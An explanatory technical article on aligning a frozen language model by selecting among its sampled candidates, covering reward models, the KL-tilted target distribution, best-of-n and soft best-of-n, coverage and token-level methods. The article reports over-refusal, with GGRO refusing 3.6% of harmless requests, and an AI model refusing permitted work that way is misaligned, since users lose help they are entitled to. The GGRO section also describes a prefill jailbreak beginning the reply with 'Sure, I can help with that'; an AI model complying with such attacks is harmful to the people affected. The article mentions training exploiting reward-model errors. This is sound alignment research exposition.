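# Aligning language models by selecting among a frozen model's candidates

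## What it means to align a model by selection

Aligning a language model by selection means improving the responses its users receive without retraining it. For each request, the frozen model generates several candidates, and a separate program, the scorer, determines which of them the user gets.

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and the software runs the model three times. One answer is that the sky reflects the ocean. Another is that it has something to do with the atmosphere. The third is that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, so blue reaches the eye from every part of the sky. The scorer gives these answers 0, 1 and 2 points, and the user receives the one about scattering. The model could already produce that answer, but only rarely, and a user who got a single random answer would most often have received the one about the ocean.

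The more familiar approach is to keep training the model until it gives the better answer on its own. Selection and further training both aim, at least approximately, at the same probability distribution over answers.

### Where the candidates come from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Selection is possible because the draws are random, so one question can yield many different answers.

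These probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to maximise the log-probability of a very large body of text. A model with only this training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then produced text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009.

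Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the model's training on prompts paired with good answers, usually written by people. This teaches the model to respond to a request, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe several limits in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Good example answers are expensive. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct answer to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

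Selection can start from a model that has only been pretrained or from a fine-tuned one. The frozen model that supplies the candidates is called the reference model.

### The reward model

The most common kind of scorer, the reward model, is trained on comparisons between answers. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human judge preferred that answer. To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on thousands of such pairs.

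The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. In the sky example, the reward model therefore predicts that 88% of judges would choose the scattering answer over the ocean one. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the judge chose the higher-scoring candidate and 2.13 if the judge chose the other. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their reward models this way in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

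The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 points to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. This does not affect choosing the best of several answers, but it matters when the scorer has to decide whether a single answer is good enough, because pairwise comparisons do not fix a threshold.

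### The target: a tilted distribution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change the language model's weights. Lambert describes it as one part of current post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Simply maximising reward would be a mistake, even with a perfect reward model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the optimum would be a model that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text and never produces anything else. With an imperfect reward model there is the further danger that training exploits its errors. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Write p for the reference model's distribution over answers y to a prompt x, and q for the new one. The objective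 is to choose q to maximise

(average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from q) − (1/beta) × KL(q ‖ p).

The KL divergence is the average of log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A larger beta means stronger steering because it reduces the weight of the penalty.

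This problem has an exact solution:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(beta × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

In the tilted distribution, each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. The meaning of beta varies between papers, which causes a lot of confusion. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) also uses exp(beta × r), but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses beta for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of beta here.

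Suppose the three answers about the sky are the only possible ones, their reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and beta is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the ocean | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| Something atmospheric | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| Scattering | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, at a KL divergence of 0.30 nats, so the objective is about 0.77. The unchanged model scores 0.5. Always giving the scattering answer would get the full reward of 2, but the KL divergence would be 2.30 nats and the objective −0.30. With beta at 3, the tilted probabilities become 0.01, 0.13 and 0.86. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero for any beta.

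### Into the weights, or at the moment of answering

Nobody can compute the table for a real model, so every practical method is an approximation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them.

Preference training puts the approximation into the weights. In RLHF, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the answers that scored well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. Taking logarithms in the formula for q expresses the reward as (1/beta) × log(q/p) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so that term, which contains Z(x), cancels. Developers can then use the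 resulting loss to train the language model directly on the preference pairs. After either kind of training, the model answers with one draw, as usual.

Selection leaves the weights unchanged and approximates the tilted distribution at inference time. Rejection sampling, a textbook procedure, samples from that distribution exactly. It draws an answer from the reference model, keeps it with probability exp(beta × (its reward − the highest possible reward)), and otherwise draws again. In the sky example, with beta at 1, it keeps the ocean answer 14% of the time, the atmospheric answer 37% of the time and the scattering answer always. The kept answers follow the tilted proportions of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and each takes 3.4 draws on average.

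A reward model usually has no known maximum, though, and steering strongly towards rare answers can take a very large number of draws, so practical methods fix the number in advance. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a procedure that draws n answers and picks one at random, with weights exp(beta × reward). The KL divergence between its output distribution and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The more common best-of-n method returns the answer with the highest score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that for long answers this method also comes close to the tilted distribution, under the unrealistic assumption that tokens are independent. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to tokens that depend on recent context, with rewards that add up along the text. These results are of limited practical use because n has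 to grow exponentially with length. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer requires about 22,000 samples.

Korbak and colleagues infer from the shared target that there are two separate ways to fail. The target can be wrong, because the reward does not capture what people want, or the approximation to the target can be poor. Moving from training to selection changes only the approximation, so a bad reward model harms both methods.

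Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, divide the field into "generator improvement" and "inference-time add-on" methods. A retrained generator takes less computation to run, but its reward is fixed during training. With an add-on, operators can change the scorer, or how strongly it affects the output, without retraining the model, but each answer takes more computation.

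### What the scorer chooses, and how

Selection can be among whole responses, passages or single tokens. Selecting among whole responses is conceptually simplest, since the scorer evaluates finished text. Selecting by passage means generating several continuations of fixed length, keeping one and continuing from it. Mudgal and colleagues illustrate this with four continuations of four tokens each. Selecting by token means applying the scorer before every word or piece of a word.

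Smaller units are harder to score because the answer is still unfinished. Sampling from the exact tilted distribution would require multiplying each token's probability by the average of exp(beta × reward) over every way the reference model might finish the answer. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, note that this average is intractable and that token-level methods do not match it. One substitute is to estimate the average reward of the continuations with a value model and multiply by exp(beta × average reward). If answers following a token earn 0 or 2 with equal chance and beta is 1, the average reward is 1, so the value-model factor is 2.7, while the exact factor is 4.2. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the value-model rule is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time, which is a more restrictive problem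 than the RLHF problem.

Scorers also differ in how they select among the candidates. A scorer can rank them and keep the top one, as in best-of-n, or reweight them, raising some probabilities and lowering others before a random draw. It can also accept or reject candidates one at a time, as *Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025) does with single tokens. Ranking always selects the highest-scoring candidate, so the scorer's errors directly affect what the user sees. Reweighting keeps some of the reference model's variety, but also some of its worse answers.

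### Neighbouring methods

Selection methods belong to a larger group of alignment methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies this group by whether a method acts before, during or after text generation. Selection falls into two of these categories, since reweighting tokens happens during generation and filtering finished answers happens after it. Unlike the other methods, selection gives the user only text that the reference model proposed.

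Prompting changes what the model proposes. Pan and colleagues cite URIAL, a method that puts three worked examples and a system prompt before the user's question and brings a pretrained model close to fine-tuned ones. Editing changes an answer after it is complete. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes methods that add a module to rewrite the model's output, and the result may be text the model would not have produced. Activation steering intervenes inside the network. *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering, contrasts it with filtering and reranking, which act only on the output. Developers can combine these methods, for instance by prompting a model and then selecting among its answers.

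### Origins

Selection was first used in work on human preferences as a by-product of RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were training models to summarise Reddit posts. As "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning", they sampled up to 512 summaries from a fine-tuned model, scored them with a reward model and took the best. They used the results to train later reward models and to study what happens as selection on the same score gets stronger.

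Token-level selection came instead from attempts to control style and topic. Researchers had been reweighting next-token probabilities since at least 2017, with mixed results. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained small classifiers to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have a desired property, then multiplied the frozen model's token probabilities by that prediction. For speed, they considered only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. In one test, the frozen model, GPT2-Medium, had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. On its own, it never succeeded. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time and the classifier-guided version 44%, though the guided version's lines were less grammatical than the original model's. The automatic check was narrow, since Shakespeare's own lines passed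 it only 45% of the time.

Later that year, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made selection the main method. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 human demonstrations of answering questions with a web browser, sampled 64 answers per question from the largest model and returned the one the reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Both figures reflect fine-tuning as well as selection. Judges preferred the selected answers to single answers from the same fine-tuned model 68% of the time, which is a cleaner measure of the effect of selection.

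## The candidates a frozen model supplies

A scorer can choose only among the candidates it receives. These candidates depend on the reference model and a few sampling settings, and the settings can exclude a good answer before the scorer runs.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Greedy text is often dull and repetitive, and best-of-n gains nothing from it because all n answers are the same.

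Sampling from the full vocabulary risks picking an unsuitable token, because there are tens of thousands of them and their tiny probabilities add up. If they hold 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and a single odd token can spoil everything after it. Truncation sets their probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is smaller when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens.

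Suppose an answer begins "The sky is blue because" and only five tokens can come next. Of these, we want "air", which leads to the explanation about scattering.

| Token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.6 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| of | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
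| **air** | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| sunlight | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k removes "air". Temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 each keep it when used alone, but together they remove it, because the lower temperature raises the combined probability of the top three tokens above 0.95. No scorer can select "air" after it is removed. Even without truncation, a low temperature increases the advantage in beta × reward that "air" needs to become as likely as "It". At temperature 1, "It" is 8 times as likely as "air", so "air" needs an advantage of 2.1. At 0.6, "It" is 34 times as likely, so "air" needs an advantage of 3.5.

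Truncation can remove a token without removing the idea it would have expressed, since "the" can still lead to "the air scatters blue light". It does the most harm when a single token determines what follows, such as the "cannot" in a refusal.

### Drawing whole answers

To select among complete responses, the software first samples n of them independently. If each draw has probability a of being a wanted answer, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − a)^n. The scattering answer had a probability of 0.1, so three draws include it only 27% of the time, and 22 draws are needed for a 90% chance of including it. At a probability of 0.001, the same chance requires about 2,300 draws.

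Independent draws can also repeat one another. A higher temperature makes them more varied but adds errors to each one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, point out that when the reference model has only been pretrained, many draws continue the prompt instead of answering it, so drawing more samples can be an inefficient way to find a good answer. They also treat the temperature, stopping rule and length limit as part of the reference distribution. By that definition, two selection methods tested with different settings start from different reference distributions, even if the weights are identical.

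### Where aligned tokens rank

Selection is practical only if the reference model gives good candidates a reasonable probability. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) checked this token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, which introduced the prompting method URIAL. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, a model trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the pretrained Llama-2-7b the same prompt and answer so far, and looked up how it ranked the chat model's next token.

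The pretrained model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of 7B models, two of them trained with SFT alone, the paper reports that 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, although the 92.2% figure implies nearly 8% for the Llama chat model. The largest shifts were mostly in tokens related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Factual content mostly came from tokens that the pretrained model also ranked first. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a newer Llama model responding to harmful requests.

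These figures overstate how well the pretrained model would do on its own, because at every position it was continuing text that the chat model had written. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", it could answer the question fluently, but it might never have produced that opening itself. Rank also only loosely indicates probability, since a second-ranked token can have a probability of 40% or 0.1%.

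The result is more encouraging for token-level selection than for best-of-n. Suppose 10 tokens in a 200-token answer fall outside the top three, and the reference model gives each a probability of 10%. A token-level scorer with 40 candidates per step can choose all of them. Best-of-n draws complete answers, and each draw has a one in 10 billion chance of containing all ten. Other wordings may be just as good, so the real odds of drawing a good answer are better than that, but the shares that Lin and colleagues measured are little help in estimating them.

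Later tests cover reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which software checks whether each answer is correct. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats the ranking test with Qwen3-8B on reasoning problems. After SFT, 78.9% of the trained model's tokens were the original model's first choice and 5.5% were outside its top three, close to the 2023 result. After RLVR, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%.

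*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the full token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR. The distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for one trained version, DAPO, and at more than 98% for another, SimpleRL. Where they differed substantially, the trained model's top token was among the original model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. At about 5% of those positions, DAPO's top token had a probability below 1% in the original model.

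The few changed tokens can matter a lot. "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that" differ by one word. Meng and colleagues measured the effect by swapping tokens between the models on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The pretrained model got 8% right and SimpleRL 25%. When the pretrained model wrote the answers but used SimpleRL's tokens where the two strongly disagreed, changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4%, was enough to reach SimpleRL's accuracy. In the other direction, using about 29 of the pretrained model's tokens per answer lowered SimpleRL's accuracy to 8%. Reproducing DAPO's larger gain, to 44%, took about 280 tokens per answer.

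A few well-placed choices can therefore be enough for selection. Finding them is harder than the experiment suggests, because the trained model supplied both the places to intervene and the tokens to use, and a scorer has to identify both without that model. The gains from preference training may also come mostly from a small share of tokens. *ConfPO* (2025) reports that the tokens a model is least confident about drive most of the improvement.

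### Coverage

Coverage describes how much probability the reference model gives to the responses one would like to select. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it with a coefficient. Let p be the reference distribution and q the distribution one would like to match. Then

C = average of q(y | x) / p(y | x) over answers drawn from q.

A higher coefficient means worse coverage. If q always gives one answer, C is 1 divided by that answer's reference probability. A q that always gives the scattering answer therefore has a coefficient of 10. The tilted distribution from the sky example, with beta at 1, has a coefficient of only 1.8, because it still gives the other answers most of the time.

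The scorer's error also matters. Huang and colleagues define it as the average squared difference between the scorer's reward and the true reward, over answers drawn from the reference model. They measure the result by regret, the average true reward under q minus the average true reward that the selection rule achieves. They prove that no selection rule can guarantee a regret below

1/4 × √(C × mean squared error).

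If the coefficient is 100 and the scorer's root-mean-square error is 0.05, the mean squared error is 0.0025 and the bound is 1/4 × √(100 × 0.0025) = 0.125. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, that is an eighth of the range and 2.5 times the scorer's typical error.

This is because the error is an average over what the reference model usually produces. A coefficient of 100 can mean that the wanted answer comes up in 1% of draws. A scorer that is wrong by 0.5 about that answer and exactly right about everything else would then have a mean squared error of only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Drawing more samples does not help, because the scorer gives the wanted answer the wrong score every time it appears. The bound halves if the scorer's root-mean-square error is halved or if the wanted answer becomes four times as likely.

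This is a worst-case result. For any given rule, some combination of rewards and scorer is this bad, but real scorers may spread their errors more evenly. The theorem also covers only coefficients of 16 or more, so it does not apply to the sky example. Huang and colleagues also analyse best-of-n and propose an algorithm that matches the bound up to constant factors.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

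If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on answers that a model could already give, a good scorer and enough samples could recover much of its benefit from the frozen model. Selection can recover less of that benefit if reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) extends what a model can solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which is also what best-of-k would achieve with a perfect scorer. On mathematics, code and visual reasoning, RLVR-trained models did better with one sample, but their starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B starting model solved about 9% more of the problems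 at k = 128. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, did extend what a model could solve.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing does not explain the result there. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the combination that removed "air" in the table, so they measured only what the models could do under those settings.

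Several replies complicate this finding. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training while other problems stopped being solved, so the total number solved can fall despite real gains. But 256 failures do not prove that a model lacks an ability, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 about 77% of the time. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests models that use tools and reports that the trained model's lead grew with the number of samples, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

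Training can also destroy coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that this happens mainly when correct answers are rare, because training can reinforce a wrong approach before the model has sampled a right one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the starting model is to solving the task. That fits the evidence better than either extreme. Concentration seems to account for much of the gain on familiar problems, while new abilities seem more likely on problems at the edge of what a model can do and on tasks with many steps.

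These findings apply only partly to preferences. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, while a request for advice has many good ones, so a reference model may well cover good advice better than hard proofs. But pass@k relies on a checker that recognises every correct answer, and a reward model trained on human judgements is far less reliable. A preference scorer may therefore pick a bad candidate even when high pass@k shows that the pool contains good ones.

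### Adding tokens the model did not propose

Selection cannot return an answer that the model never proposes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) raises this objection to best-of-n and similar methods, and responds by adding tokens to the pool. Its method, GGRO, generates text greedily until the model becomes uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its distribution. It then picks a "nudging token" using the gradient of the reward model's score, which estimates how changing each token would change the score. GGRO puts this token at the start of the latest segment and has the language model rewrite the rest. After up to eight versions, it keeps the one with the highest reward and continues to the next segment.

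The clearest gains came on harmful requests where the attacker had begun the model's reply with "Sure, I can help with that." These requests are hard for selection because alignment training has its largest effect on the opening tokens, which the attacker has supplied. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered harmfully 54% of the time on its own, 34% with best-of-64 and 26% with GGRO. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient step and sampled segments from the model instead, GGRO's rate rose to 38%, so the added tokens appear to be responsible for much of the gain.

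The advantage was small elsewhere. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, removing the gradient step lowered accuracy only from 54.0% to 52.9%. In a comparison of helpfulness, the judge model preferred GGRO's answer 45.3% of the time and best-of-64's 44.7%, and called the rest ties. GGRO also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, against 0.4% for best-of-64. The competing sampling methods used top-k 40 and temperature 0.7, so they drew from a truncated pool. The tests paired each language model with a reward model from the same family. The method also needs the reward model's gradients, which a scorer behind an ordinary interface does not provide.

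GGRO leaves the weights frozen, but not all of its text comes from the reference model. Taking all the text from that model offers some protection against a bad scorer, because the model rarely produces nonsense. When Lin and Zhang drew nudging tokens at random from the gradient-based distribution instead of taking the top one, the method often inserted incoherent tokens, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 95% to 89%.

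## Choosing among complete responses

Best-of-n selects among complete responses in three steps:

1. Draw n responses to the prompt independently from the reference model.
2. Run the scorer on each response.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives reranking and rejection sampling as other names for best-of-n. The second name is confusing because best-of-n, unlike textbook rejection sampling, always stops after n draws.

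### What n draws achieve

Each response has a quantile u, the probability that a new draw from the reference model would score lower. A response at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of draws. If scores are continuous, so that no two draws tie, the quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The best of n draws has a quantile below t only if all n draws do, which happens with probability t^n. The quantile of the chosen response therefore follows a Beta(n, 1) distribution, with density n × t^(n−1).

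Best-of-n's win rate against a single draw is the average of u, which is n/(n+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give an intuitive reason in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. When the n candidates are pooled with the single draw, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, and n of them are best-of-n's candidates.

The KL divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)), or log n + (n−1) × (average of log u). Under Beta(n, 1) the average of log u is −1/n, so

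KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate by the scorer's own judgement | Chance of a response from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 81% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 99.9% |

These figures are the same for every model and scorer. Even a scorer with a meaningless criterion would reach 98.5% at n = 64, so the win rate in the table measures how strongly the method selects, not response quality. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers had a win rate of only 68% with human judges.

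The KL divergence also grows slowly, by less than 0.7 nats each time n doubles. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats.

The same post describes an efficient way to estimate the quality of best-of-n for several values of n. Researchers draw one set of N responses, rank them by score and consider every subset of size n. The response ranked k from the bottom has the highest score in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The weighted average of the responses' true quality estimates the quality of best-of-2, and the same four responses can be reused for n = 3.

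### When responses repeat

Papers on best-of-n long used log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that for real language models it is only an upper bound. Their responses are discrete, so several of the n draws can be identical, and a repeated response gives the scorer nothing new to choose. If all rewards differ, the exact probability of returning response y is

F(y)^n − G(y)^n,

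where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower.

Take two equally likely responses, one better than the other, and let n = 4. Best-of-4 returns the worse response only if all four draws produce it, which has probability 1/16. The true KL divergence is

1/16 × log((1/16)/(1/2)) + 15/16 × log((15/16)/(1/2)) = −0.13 + 0.59 = 0.46 nats,

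while the formula gives 0.64. The win rate is 72%, not 80%, because many comparisons are ties. However large n becomes, the true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the win rate below 75%. The formula grows without limit.

The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, the bound is 0.008 nats, so the formula is fine for long, open-ended answers. It does badly on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", which Beirami and colleagues tried with Gemma 9B IT. They propose an estimate that also uses the reference probability of the chosen response, which gives 0.50 in the two-response example. Because the old formula overstates the divergence, studies that used it to plot quality against divergence made best-of-n look somewhat worse than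 it was.

### Why best-of-n comes close to the tilted distribution

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n and RLHF both multiply a response's reference probability by a factor that increases with its score. For RLHF's tilted distribution, the factor is proportional to exp(beta × r), where r is the reward. For best-of-n with continuous scores, it is n × u^(n−1), where u is the probability that a random response from the reference model scores no higher. This equals n × exp((n−1) × log u), so best-of-n is also a tilted distribution, with log u in place of the reward and n − 1 in place of beta.

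The two distributions are identical if log u increases linearly with the score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved that, for continuous scores, this is the only such case. It requires that there be a highest possible score and that the amounts by which responses fall short of it follow an exponential distribution with mean (n−1)/beta. A real reward model's scores are not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

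The match can still be good when the condition fails. In the sky example, best-of-3 returns the three answers with probabilities 0.22, 0.51 and 0.27. Its average reward is 1.055, at a KL divergence of 0.32 nats. The highest average reward possible at that divergence is 1.092, which the tilted distribution with beta = 1.04 achieves. A lemma in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* shows that if a method stays within the same KL budget and its average reward is e below the optimum, its KL divergence from the optimal tilted distribution is at most beta × e. For best-of-3, this bound is 1.04 × 0.037, or about 0.04 nats.

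Best-of-n comes even closer to the optimum when measured by win rate. Gui and colleagues derive the highest win rate possible at each KL divergence. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats and a win rate of 80%, while the highest possible at that divergence is 80.4%. At n = 16, the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

A larger n steers the output more strongly, but it does not approximate a given tilted distribution more accurately. Best-of-20 returns the scattering answer 88% of the time, which is close to the tilted distribution for beta = 3 but far from the one for beta = 1. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that best-of-n need not approximate the tilted distribution at finite n. It describes a variant, Best-of-Poisson, that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and comes close to the tilted distribution if rewards are uniformly distributed.

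### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n separates the strength of steering from the number of draws:

1. Draw n responses independently from the reference model.
2. Give each response the weight exp(beta × score).
3. Return one of them at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

As beta goes to zero, the method returns a random candidate, which is the same as using the reference model alone. As beta grows, the method approaches best-of-n. The table shows both methods applied to the sky example, with beta set to 1 for the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n.

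| Answer | Reference | Tilted | Best-of-3 | Best-of-20 | Soft best-of-3 | Soft best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the ocean | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Something atmospheric | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Scattering | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

With three draws, best-of-n happens to be nearer the target. With 20, soft best-of-n has nearly reached it and best-of-n has gone far past.

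*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

log(1 + (C − 1)/n),

where C is the coverage coefficient of the tilted distribution. (The paper writes C − 1 as the squared coefficient of variation of exp(beta × reward), which is the same quantity.) In the sky example C is 1.8, so 20 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.04 nats. The paper also proves that no better rate than 1/n is possible in general.

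The number of draws this requires grows quickly with beta. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper gives a bound of sinh²(beta/2)/n. Guaranteeing a bound of 0.1 nats takes 3 draws with beta at 1, about 370 with beta at 5 and about 55,000 with beta at 10. Soft best-of-n therefore suits mild steering, though these are worst-case numbers.

Soft best-of-n also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, but in soft best-of-n it has the same effect as doubling beta. Soft best-of-20 still returns the ocean answer 30% of the time. That rate matches the tilted distribution, but best-of-n is better for a user who wants a correct explanation.

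Another option is to keep drawing until a response scores above a threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a quarter of draws pass, it needs four draws on average and reaches a win rate of 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But it moves 1.39 nats from the reference model, and best-of-10 reaches a win rate of 91% at about that distance. Rewind-and-repeat therefore has a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but a lower one at the same distance from the reference model. It also needs a meaningful threshold, which a reward model trained only on comparisons does not provide.

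### Designs of reranker

Anything that can rank responses can serve as the scorer, but in practice rerankers usually use a scalar reward model, a judge model or a pairwise preference model.

A scalar reward model learns from labelled pairs but scores one response at a time, so ranking n responses takes n runs.

Best-of-n uses only the order of these scores, which affects how one should judge it. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure a scorer's error by how often it ranks two typical responses differently from the true reward, and they measure success by win rate. By these measures, they prove that best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal using squared error in the scores and average true reward. Sriraman and Block reply that averaging a reward may not be meaningful when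 it is known only through comparisons.

That is a good argument for everyday preferences between chat answers. It is weaker where some failures are much worse than others, because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as one loss each. In both analyses, true quality can fall when n is too large.

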